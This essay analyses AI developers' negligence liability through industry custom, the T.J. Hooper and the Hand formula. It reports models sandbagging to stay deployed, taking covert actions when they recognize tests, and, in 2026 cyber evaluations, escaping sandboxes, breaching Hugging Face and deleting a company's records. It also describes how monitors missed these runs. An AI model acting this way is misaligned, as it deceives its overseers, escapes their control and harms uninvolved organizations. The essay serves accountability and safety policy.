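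According to these figures, the model saves experts a great deal of time, but what they produce with it still doesn't look workable. The participants also had to estimate what they would have achieved without the model, which people may do badly. A controlled trial would give one group the model, withhold it from another and compare the results. The Future of Life Institute looks for such trials as a separate indicator because they come closer to measuring how much the model adds to a person's ability to do harm, which is what a developer needs to know.

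Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the second biological level, but complains that the company never made clear what score would have put it there. Without a threshold fixed in advance, each new model can score a little higher than the last and still pass. Comparisons with earlier models, a common way of reporting safety results, have the same problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests drawn from real use and from red-teaming. The reported improvement does not establish whether either model was safe enough.

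A numerical threshold makes it easier to identify what people disagree about. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development in a sustained way. Around the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the doubling threshold as crossed. The central estimate is just below the threshold and the upper one is well above it, so the dispute is about how much caution the uncertainty calls for. A jury could follow that argument far more easily than one about a threshold that exists only as the company's overall impression.

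### The ceiling and the floor

Developers also rely on benchmarks, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of them for safety. Most benchmarks record how often a model succeeds. This average does not show the best the model can do or how badly it can fail on an easy task.

A model might answer 97 percent of 500 easy questions correctly on a single try. If testers repeat each question several times in slightly different words, it might get only 86 percent right every time. The model would then be unreliable on 70 questions, rather than the 15 suggested by the first score.

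Safety testers need to see a model's best responses to judge whether it could help design a weapon, since one good answer may be enough to do harm. They need to see its worst responses when the question is whether it will refuse such a request or respond sensibly to a suicidal teenager.

An average refusal rate can be badly misleading here. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9 percent of the time, and an attacker tries 1,000 different wordings. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

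1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent. A real attacker would learn from each failure, which raises the odds, and a developer that monitors its users might cut him off after twenty attempts, which lowers them. Neither effect shows up in the 99.9 percent. A developer that reports only that figure has followed a common practice and left out most of what a prudent person would want to know.

### Models that recognize a test

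A test for deception is useful only if the model behaves the same way during the test as it would elsewhere. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behavior accordingly. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness.

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of staged scenarios, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal evidence connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The share of transcripts scoring at least 6 was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The pseudonymous *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation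 awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects these figures and objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, in which direction or by how much.

The objection seems right. If the model behaved better because it noticed the test, the audit made it look safer than it is. But a model can also notice a test and misbehave anyway. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that when Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark, it saw the highest rate of spoken test recognition it had ever seen. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and described scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots", yet it still took covert actions. It also deliberately underperformed in order to stay in deployment, which is known as sandbagging. Sandbagging threatens capability tests as well, because a model that hides its abilities will get a reassuringly low score.

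Researchers can directly measure how a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behavior. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, an evaluator describes an experiment using transcripts in which a model had reasoned that it was being tested. Covert behavior increased when the researchers removed that reasoning, and decreased when they inserted similar reasoning into transcripts that had none. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the reasoning. The effect was far from total, and they could not fully explain why. Deleting the visible reasoning may leave some awareness in the model's internal states.

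Developers know about the problem. Anthropic's August risk report lists, among its limitations, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more widespread than the company believes. OpenAI added to the Astra card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A developer that tells a court its tests found no deception can expect the plaintiff to quote such passages. The plaintiff can also ask why the developer did not repeat its tests with the model's evaluation awareness removed, and saying that few other companies do so will be a poor answer.

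## The T.J. Hooper and custom as evidence of reasonable care

The defense that few other companies take a precaution has been weak in American courts since at least 1932, when a federal appeals court in New York decided *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs had each lost a coal barge in a storm, and their owner denied that it had any duty to equip them with radios. Judge Hand (1932) held the owner liable, even though only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios.

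### The storm and the forecast

The *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose* left Virginia on March 7, 1928, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on March 8 they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter, but the weather was fair and they kept going. A gale caught them the next day off Atlantic City, some sixty or seventy miles farther north, when turning back might have been more dangerous than going on. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak, its pumps failed, and it sank after the crew got off.

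The owners of the coal sued the barge company, and the barge company sued the owner of the tugs. Because the case fell under admiralty law, a judge heard it without a jury. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the trial judge, Coxe, found that the barges had been unfit for the voyage. The appeals court agreed, so the barge company had to bear part of the loss. The tugs' owner was also liable if its captains should have taken shelter.

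A station at Arlington, Virginia, broadcast weather forecasts at ten in the morning and ten at night. The morning forecast on March 8 was for increasing easterly winds the next day. Four other tugs, which had left Virginia the same afternoon with similar tows, put in at the breakwater. The evening forecast was worse, predicting winds becoming "fresh to strong." The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* heard neither broadcast. Each had his own radio aboard, but neither set worked properly. The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

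Hand thought that a prudent captain who heard the evening forecast would have taken shelter at the breakwater, and the captain of the *Montrose* testified that he certainly would have. A suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. These tugs particularly needed one because they could barely maneuver with heavy barges strung out half a mile behind them, and their captains had no other way to learn of dangerous weather ahead. Hand concluded that the tugs were unseaworthy without working radios and that their unseaworthiness caused the loss.

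The remaining objection was that the trade had not generally adopted radios. Hand accepted that in most cases reasonable prudence is common prudence, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available ..." A trade can therefore never set its own test, however persuasive its habits. Some precautions are so imperative that a defendant has no excuse for omitting them, even if everyone else does too.

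To prove causation, the plaintiffs could show what competitors did with the missing information on the same day, which few plaintiffs can do. Captains of three of the tugs that took shelter testified that radio reports had influenced them, although two had also seen other tugs turning in. The equivalent in an AI case would be evidence that a rival developer ran the omitted test on a similar model, got a bad result and held the model back.

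### Two counts of the same radios

The two judges reached the same result but disagreed about whether tugs customarily carried radios. Coxe relied on the captain of one of the sheltering tugs, who testified that 90 percent of the tugs on that coast had radios and that he considered them necessary equipment. Coxe found that the use of radios amounted "almost to a universal practice," and that the owner therefore had a duty to supply sets that worked. Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all." One company supplied its tugs with radios, and the others left the matter to their crews.

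Both descriptions could be accurate, because Coxe counted the tugs that carried radios and Hand counted the companies that provided them. Many of the radios in Coxe's count belonged to the captains. His figure of 90 percent was also one witness's estimate, the kind of evidence that Bernstein found in many contract cases. Coxe contradicted himself about that witness's own radio, reporting first that the tug's owner had supplied it and then that it belonged to the captain.

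The choice of count affects what the case decided. If Coxe was right, the tugs' owner had fallen short of a custom, but if Hand was right, the trade had no settled practice and the court sided with the company that took more care. Hand wrote that when some people in a trade have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others "too slack." On either count, the owner had not followed a settled custom, so Hand's remark about a whole calling was dictum, a statement that the court did not need for its decision and that does not bind later courts.

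Courts adopted the principle, although scholars such as Epstein (1992, *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*) have objected to it. It had some precedent in an 1843 decision, which Hand (1947) recounts in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. A schooner with nobody aboard broke loose in Provincetown Harbor and ran down another ship, and the court held the schooner liable even though leaving ships unattended was the custom there.

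The same ambiguity could arise with AI tests. Suppose researchers at four of the five invented companies try the unlocked test on most new models out of curiosity, while only one company requires it before release. A plaintiff would count the models tested, as Coxe counted tugs with radios, while a developer would count the companies that require the test. A developer that relies on its researchers' curiosity also takes the risk that the tugs' owner took, because nobody is responsible for making sure the test happens or works.

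### The rule in the Restatements

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarizes the common law in its Restatements, which courts often follow although they are not binding. Under section 295A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a jury considers customs but is not bound by them where a reasonable person would not follow them.

Under Section 13 of the *Restatement (Third)*, compliance with a custom is evidence that the defendant was not negligent, but the jury may still find negligence (Wiggins 2017, *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School*). Departure from a custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but it is also not conclusive.

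Judges give jurors a version of this rule. Under New Mexico's model instruction, published by NMOneSource, compliance with industry customs "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive." The main exception is medicine, where professional custom itself sets the standard of care, according to H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*.

Breaking a custom is less serious for a defendant than breaking a safety statute. *What Does Law Have to Do With It?* (Kritchevsky, 2018) gives the example of a child who drowns in a hotel's unfenced pool. If a local law required a fence, the hotel is generally negligent per se, meaning that the violation itself establishes a lack of reasonable care. If only an industry custom or a private safety guideline called for the fence, the jury weighs the hotel's failure to follow it along with the other evidence.

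Courts did not always treat customs differently from statutes. In the first negligence per se case, in 1841, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered it negligence in itself to anchor a ship at night in a busy river without the customary lights. The case involved no statute. Kritchevsky finds no clear explanation in the later cases of why statutes kept this effect and customs lost it. An AI developer benefits from the change, because it can skip a customary evaluation and still try to persuade a jury that it had a good reason.

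### A plaintiff who relied on custom

In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco was getting out of the bath in his New York apartment when the glass door shattered and cut him badly. He had assumed the door was safety glass, but it was ordinary glass, which looks the same. According to Fuchsberg (1982) in *Trimarco v. Klein*, an expert testified for Trimarco that shatterproof materials had been in common use for bathroom enclosures since the early 1950s. The landlords' own manager agreed that since at least 1965, landlords who had to install glass in these enclosures had customarily used plastic or safety glass.

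The jury awarded Trimarco $240,000, after a deduction for his own carelessness. An intermediate court dismissed the case, holding that the landlords had no duty to replace the door unless Trimarco or an earlier accident had alerted them to the danger. New York's highest court disagreed and held that a jury could find for him on this evidence.

Fuchsberg wrote that custom is useful evidence because it reflects the judgment and experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives others an opportunity to learn of the safer method. A custom must be well enough defined in the defendant's own line of business that the defendant knew or should have known of it, but it need not be universal. The jurors must also be satisfied that the custom is reasonable. Fuchsberg quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had written that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought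 to be done," but that reasonable prudence fixes the standard.

Trimarco still faced a second trial on liability. The trial judge had let the jury consider a statute requiring safety glass in new installations, and the high court ruled this was a mistake because the statute did not cover his older door.

The custom did not quite cover his door either, because landlords used safety glass when they installed a door, and his landlords had left the old one in place. Fuchsberg thought the jury should decide whether safety glass had become so cheap, available and common that keeping the old glass was no longer reasonable. A developer could face the same argument about a model that it released in 2024 and still sells. If the unlocked test becomes customary for new models in 2027, a jury could ask why the developer never ran it on the old one.

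### A defendant who relied on custom

In the *Ludman* case, a foul ball fractured the skull of Spencer Ludman, a high school baseball player in Iowa, while he stood in an opening in the visitors' dugout fence in 2011. He sued the host school, relying partly on a consensus standard from the American Society for Testing and Materials that recommended fencing the whole front of a sunken dugout.

The school wanted an architect to testify about nine other dugouts in its conference, seven of which had two openings in front, like its own. The trial judge excluded this evidence, comparing the school to a speeding driver who points out that all the cars around him are speeding too. The Iowa Supreme Court rejected the comparison because a speed limit is a law, and no law specified how the school should build a dugout. It ordered a new trial, partly so that the jury could hear about the other dugouts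 and weigh the custom against the written standard.

Wiggins also described limits on evidence of this kind. In one earlier case, the Iowa court held that design criteria for bridges on public highways did not establish a custom for bridges on private roads. In another, it refused to admit testimony that people commonly dumped spoiled molasses wherever they could, because the testimony showed only that they took no precautions.

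Plaintiffs could raise both objections against AI developers. The customary tests for a chatbot that answers questions may have little relevance to an agent that can spend a customer's money. And if most developers released such agents without testing them, a court might regard this custom as a shared failure to take care, like the dumping of the molasses.

### Why departure hurts more than compliance helps

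Departing from custom usually hurts a defendant more than complying with it helps, although the two halves of section 13 look symmetrical. If a plaintiff proves that a developer skipped a test most of its competitors were running, the developer can hardly use its best excuses, that the test was impossible, unaffordable or unheard of. It has to explain why it took less care than they did. A developer that proves compliance has shown only that it "has behaved in an ordinary way," in the words of a comment on section 13 that H2O quotes, and the plaintiff can reply that the ordinary way was careless.

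This is an inference from what each kind of evidence proves, and it will not hold in every case. In *Bianca v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (1972), the Illinois Appellate Court gave one reason compliance can be persuasive: custom is a sign of "far-reaching consequences if a higher standard is required." Jurors who find a developer careless for omitting a test that nobody runs are in effect condemning the whole industry, which some will hesitate to do.

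Section 13 applies only to departures from custom that increase risk, so a developer that replaces the customary test with a better one has not given the plaintiff evidence of negligence. The developer may have to convince the jury that the new test is better, though, which is harder than showing that it ran the usual one.

### The Hand formula with numbers

*The T.J. Hooper* established that a court may demand more than custom, but Hand did not propose a general method for deciding how much more until *Carroll Towing*, fifteen years later. In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's deckhand and a harbormaster had adjusted its lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs nearby could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the man employed to look after it, had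 gone ashore the previous afternoon.

Hand's formula, B < P × L, weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected loss it would prevent. Tugs were constantly moving barges in the crowded wartime harbor, so he thought it fair to require a bargee aboard during working hours unless the bargee had an excuse for being away.

Suppose a developer omits an evaluation that costs $2 million, and the accident it is meant to prevent would cause a loss of $10 billion. If the evaluation would have cut the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving is

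0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

which is five times the cost, so the omission was careless. If the evaluation would have cut the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, the expected saving is

0.0001 × $10 billion = $1 million

and the developer was entitled to skip it. The answer changes at 0.02 percentage points, where the expected saving equals the $2 million cost.

The industry cannot learn from experience which side of that line a new model is on. If the whole risk were below 0.02 percent per release, the evaluation could not be worth its price. But to show this with 95 percent confidence from a record without accidents, the industry would need about 15,000 comparable releases, because 0.9998 to the power of 15,000 is about 0.05. At forty releases a year, that would take 375 years, and the models would not stay comparable for even two years.

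The Second Circuit (1937), Hand's court, had already dealt with a version of this problem in a case about a moored vessel, the *Sells*. The vessel had lain safely at its berth for a month, but the court held that this alone did not measure the probability that it would break loose. Moving it would have cost very little compared with the damage it could do, so even a slight probability was enough to make the vessel liable.

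Jurors can also average over their uncertainty. If they think 0.1 and 0.01 percentage points are equally likely to be right, the expected saving is $5.5 million, and the developer should have run the evaluation. Even a one-in-nine chance that the higher figure is right would justify the cost. Ignorance about P is therefore a poor excuse for omitting a cheap test when the possible loss is huge. But jurors need some basis for choosing that probability. Each side will hire an expert to estimate it, and the defendant's expert may say that the evaluation would have made no difference.

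### Why courts return to custom

Hand himself had doubts about putting numbers into the formula. In the Second Circuit's *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he called such attempts "illusory" and useful, if at all, only for directing attention to the factor that decides the case. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, finds that Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions and argues that he did not apply it in any of them. That goes a little far, since Hand did discuss what made an accident more likely in *Carroll Towing*, though he did not try to calculate anything.

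Kelley (2001) points out in *The Carroll Towing Company Case and the Teaching of Tort Law* that appeals courts use the Hand formula mainly to explain their own rulings. Even Judge Richard Posner, its best-known judicial advocate, acknowledged that nobody had ever quantified all three of its terms in an actual lawsuit.

When judges lack the numbers for Hand's formula, they tend to look at what people in the trade do. Hand did so in *Carroll Towing* itself. He left open whether a barge needed someone aboard at night, and wrote that if custom did not require it, the situation was "one where custom should control." In 1949 his court considered a carfloat, a barge for railroad cars, that had broken loose with nobody aboard. The court did not mention the formula. As Kelley recounts, it distinguished *Carroll Towing* because carfloats had no living quarters and it was not customary to keep a man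 on them.

Posner used custom to help apply the formula in a case about a longshoreman who fell to his death through an open hatch in a ship's dark hold. Crews customarily opened hatches before sailing to speed up unloading at the next port. The longshoremen's employer had to compensate them for injuries regardless of fault. Posner reasoned that if open hatches caused many injuries, such employers would charge shipowners more, and the shipowners would change the practice if that was cheaper. He therefore considered the survival of the practice "some evidence, though not conclusive," that it was worth its risks.

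Kelley calls this unrealistic because no such company sends a bill itemizing its accident costs by cause. He also disputes Posner's estimate of P. The longshoreman had apparently gone back to steal liquor, and Posner treated such accidents as improbable partly because the plaintiff had not shown that longshoremen commonly stole from dark holds. Kelley replies that any bar owner knows people who work around liquor often steal it, so a judge who wanted the opposite result could have found the probability high.

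In *The T.J. Hooper* these difficulties hardly arose, because March gales were common off that coast and a radio was cheap. AI developers have no comparable experience of catastrophic accidents. Their customary practices may show what a test costs, but they are much weaker evidence of P, the probability of harm. If five developers all skip a test because none of them has yet had a catastrophe, their agreement adds little to what any one of them knows.

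## When an industry's own practice deserves deference

When a court finds a whole industry careless, it overrules people who do the work for a living. Jurors see one accident, years later, and have no experience running a tug company or testing an AI model. Epstein argues that courts should defer to custom more than Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* encourages them to. Whether his argument helps an AI developer depends on who was hurt and how much chance the industry has had to learn. The argument can be checked against a series of accidents in 2026, in which models undergoing cybersecurity tests reached real organizations' systems.

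### Why a custom might be right

The case for deference has three premises. Practitioners know what precautions cost and what they prevent. They bear the losses from accidents themselves, or they bargain with the people who do. Experience weeds out bad practices over time. If all three are true, a custom contains information that a jury could not assemble in a two-week trial.

A tug company, for example, knows the price of a radio, how often it breaks and how useful the forecasts are. If the company keeps losing barges, the barge owners will hire another company or demand a lower price. After enough voyages, the surviving companies should be taking roughly the precautions that are worth their cost.

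*The T.J. Hooper* itself was a dispute between businesses that had chosen to deal with one another. The coal owners and the barge company all sued under contracts, and any of them could have asked for a clause about radios. A defender of custom can say that Hand gave the barge company a precaution it had not paid for. The best reply is that radios were still new on tugs in 1928, so the trade had had few voyages to learn what they were worth.

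In *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, his reply to Rothman, Epstein accepts some of her criticisms and separates dubious customs from useful ones, but he still defends custom in many tort and contract settings.

### Customers and strangers

The argument for deferring to custom is much stronger when the injured person had a contract with the defendant than when she was a stranger. Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $1 million a year and prevent expected annual losses of $200,000 to the developer, $500,000 to its customers and $3 million to strangers. Well-informed customers would pay up to $500,000 more for a model with the precaution, so the developer gains at most $700,000 from it and leaves it out. Competitors who make the same calculation leave it out too.

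The custom is then to omit a $1 million precaution that would prevent $3.7 million of losses. This can happen even when everyone in the industry is informed and diligent. Economists call the strangers' loss an externality because it falls outside the bargain.

Liability can correct the problem by making the developer pay the strangers' $3 million. But if courts excuse every developer that follows the custom, each one goes back to comparing $1 million with $700,000, and the custom does not change. Insurance does not help either, because an insurer charges careless developers more only if it expects strangers to win their lawsuits.

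A contract does not guarantee a real bargain. H2O raises the question of how custom should matter when the parties have unequal information about the risks, and AI customers vary widely in how much they know. A bank buying a customer service model can try it for a month, negotiate over the safeguards and switch suppliers if it doesn't like the answers. A teenager who opens a free chatbot can do little more than click "accept". The industry's ordinary practice deserves considerable weight if the bank sues over a risk it could have tested for, but far less if the teenager's parents sue.

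### The price of doing something better

Deference can also discourage better safety methods. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that when courts rely on custom, they penalize innovators and reward companies that copy conventional technology. After an accident, a company with a new method has to explain it to a jury, without the ready defense of having done what everyone else does.

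Suppose the customary test leaves a 2 percent chance of a $100 million accident, and a new test at the same price leaves a 1 percent chance. After an accident, a jury would hold a developer liable 20 percent of the time if it had run the customary test and 60 percent of the time if it had run the new one. The developer's expected liability is

customary test: 0.02 × 0.2 × $100 million = $400,000

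new test: 0.01 × 0.6 × $100 million = $600,000

The new test halves the expected harm, from $2 million to $1 million, but raises the developer's expected liability by 50 percent. Switching would save the developer money only if juries held developers who used the new test liable less than 40 percent of the time.

The result depends on invented percentages, and the real penalty may be smaller. *Torts and Innovation* assumes that when a defendant departs from its industry's safety customs, courts presume negligence, which the defendant must then rebut. Section 13 of the *Restatement (Third)* creates no such presumption, and an innovator with good data could do well under it. But an innovator may lack good data on a new test, because such data usually come from people having used it.

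### The accidents of 2026

Testers measure how well a model can hack by giving it a fictional target and asking it to retrieve a hidden piece of information. They usually switch off the filters that block hacking requests from the public, to see what the model could do without them. In 2026, during such tests in three settings, models from at least four developers acted against real organizations that had nothing to do with the exercise.

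| Who ran the tests | Whose models were involved | When | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | July | Blocked, but the models got around the controls |
| Irregular, an outside evaluator | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | From January | Open by mistake |
| The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Late July | Open on purpose |

OpenAI was the first to disclose the incident publicly, on July 21. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible.

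The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in Irregular's test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, and neither company had realized it. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. In the incident with the most serious reported effects, a model downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records.

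Meta disclosed on August 5 that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside organization, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Irregular's spokesperson attributed this to the same problem that Anthropic had reported (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). OpenAI also disclosed that its models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment at Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google, the last to disclose, confirmed on September 18 that it had three incidents in May, all with the same cause.

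AISI's case was different because it had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but it acknowledges that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

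Switching off the cyber filters was clearly customary among the testers. Anthropic calls it standard, and AISI describes both disabled filters and open internet access as common practice in frontier evaluations. Practice on internet access was less uniform, since Anthropic and OpenAI had meant to seal off the tests in which their models escaped or wandered out.

None of the three organizations that published detailed reports had live monitoring that stopped these runs. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the evaluations. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). AISI caught its incident through general security monitoring of its network. Less is public about Google and Meta. In the letter, the senator questions Meta's containment, its live detection of anomalies and how it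 authorizes reduced safeguards.

Most of these facts come from the organizations that had the accidents. METR and Redwood Research have independently investigated the behavior of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents.

### What the testers knew

The developers knew more about these tests than any judge would. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the models' misbehavior in its system cards, and OpenAI knew what monitoring cost because it was monitoring other work. But Anthropic and Irregular were wrong about the most important fact about the test environment, which was whether it was connected to the internet.

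A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they could expect a test to run differently. If a developer and its evaluator each assume that the other has closed the connection, sealed testing is more a stated custom than an actual practice.

Knowledge inside a company may also fail to reach the people who need it. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed models using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that finding was, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed after a partial fix.

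Anthropic's understanding of its incidents changed as it investigated. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and that their reasoning was biased toward believing this was a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it. Google, by contrast, does not regard its own incidents as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but a developer still working out in September why its models had attacked real systems could hardly have estimated the risk well in January.

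The number of companies that follow a practice can be a poor measure of how much thought went into it. If four developers independently study a precaution and reject it, their agreement is some evidence that it isn't worthwhile. Here, four developers had hired the same evaluator, whose test environment had the same fault each time, so their agreement was worth little more than one company's judgment.

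### Who bore the losses

The organizations that the models attacked had no part in the tests and could not bargain for better precautions, because they did not know the tests were taking place. When Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face did notice an intrusion, and announced it five days before OpenAI disclosed its role.

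The intrusions also harmed the developers. OpenAI put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold and reported significant costs and delays. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and some of its higher-risk training. The developers therefore had selfish reasons to avoid such accidents, but most of this harm arose because somebody discovered the intrusions. An undiscovered intrusion does the developer almost no harm, whatever it does to the victim, so the developers' own losses were a poor guide to how much care to take.

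The same custom would deserve more weight in a dispute between a developer and its evaluator. If Anthropic and Irregular disagreed about who should have checked the connection, evidence of how developers and evaluators usually divide that job would be very useful to the court, because both companies are experts and could have settled it in their contract. The same evidence would be much less useful against a company whose data a model had deleted.

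### How quickly the industry learned

The premise about experience looks sound if one considers only events from late July onward. Within weeks, several organizations had changed their practices without a court order.

Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. Under these practices, the test environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation, tell the model which systems are in scope, and monitor it as it works. Anthropic used its bargaining power as a contracting party in a way that protects people outside the contract.

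OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. AISI is adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and will require its staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Irregular has cut off access entirely until it has a new way of containing the models, according to a person who spoke to Semafor.

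The premise looks much weaker if the delay is measured from January. Anthropic's first known incident happened that month, others followed from April, and Google's happened in May. Anthropic did not look for such incidents until OpenAI's announcement in July, although it found three of them the day after it started looking.

Rare failures are easy to miss. The three incidents in Anthropic's first report involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If a company checks a random 1 percent of its runs, the chance that it will see at least one of the six is

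1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percent. Checking 10 percent raises the chance to only 47 percent. A developer could follow a practice of spot checks for months, find nothing, and conclude that the tests were safe.

Even an accurate record goes out of date. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A hundred uneventful tests of a weak model provide little evidence about a model that can do far more with the same internet access.

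Companies must also hear about one another's accidents, and they can't learn much from a rival's accident until the rival makes it public. Sabin quotes Irregular as saying it notified the relevant developers in late July, but Google confirmed its incidents only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them.

Competition may delay improvements even when everyone sees the need for them. Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from a field-wide agreement to prevent a race to the bottom, which it thinks requires coordination with government. A developer that stops for months to rebuild its test systems may fall behind rivals that carry on. If each developer is waiting for the others, their common practice shows only that nobody wants to go first. Competition is a plausible excuse for not pausing a large training run, but it hardly excuses failing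 to check whether a test machine is online.

### Were there radios on these tugs?

In the case of the tugs, Hand asked whether a better precaution was available at a reasonable cost. For the tests at Irregular, the obvious precaution is to check the internet connection before starting. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models offline during testing is a matter of "basic control measures." CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* quotes Irregular's opinion that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind.

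Checking would also have made a difference. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. That concession helps a plaintiff, who has to prove causation.

Live monitoring was also available, at least in some form. Before the accident, OpenAI was already monitoring many of its frontier training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. Like a tug company that leaves its good radios ashore, it had a monitoring system but was not using it here. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

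But OpenAI's estimate is for the system it was using in late August, after weeks of strengthening its monitoring. The version available in early July might have done worse. Anthropic's experience suggests that a monitor's design matters a great deal. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in its incidents, but a set of monitors that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on the model's reasoning, they classified the environment as simulated.

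AISI was already using a suitable precaution, fine-grained network controls, in all its other evaluations. A plaintiff would not need to show what other evaluators did, because AISI's own practice proved that the controls were feasible.

Testers could also have checked that the models' tasks were solvable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach. Those tasks, 22 percent of the total, made up 93 percent of the tasks that the models discussed over their unauthorized communication channel. AISI likewise found that some of its instructions wrongly led a model to believe that the task had no permitted solution, although the model also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. This precaution would make it harder to test a model's limits, because such a test needs problems that no model has solved yet.

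Nearly all the developers that used Irregular appear to have failed to check the connection, since all four had models in an environment that was open by mistake. Live monitoring was patchy across the industry. Even Anthropic, which admits it relied largely on a single layer of defense, was familiar with the idea of a second, since it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran.

### The best answer for each side

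A plaintiff's best case concerns the tests at Irregular. The developers had switched off the safeguards to find out whether their models could break into computers, so they can hardly argue that a break-in was unimaginable. Checking the connection would have been a very small burden compared with the damage a capable hacker can do to a stranger's business, so even a small probability of harm would justify it under Hand's formula. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

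A developer would answer that it reasonably relied on a specialist it had hired. In American law, a company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, with exceptions for unusually dangerous work. That defense is somewhat persuasive if the contractor alone made the mistake, but less so if the two companies misunderstood each other, as Anthropic reports, because a careful customer would have asked. It also wouldn't help the developer much that only a handful of its many thousands of runs went wrong, because the check would have been so easy.

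OpenAI has a better defense for the Hugging Face breach. It had tested and validated its isolated environment, and the models escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Reasonable care does not require a company to fix a flaw it could not have found. The plaintiff would reply that everyone in computer security knows that software contains undiscovered flaws, which is the reason for having a second layer of defense. She would also ask what OpenAI did about the warning signs in May, so her case would rest less on the escape than on how long the models went unwatched.

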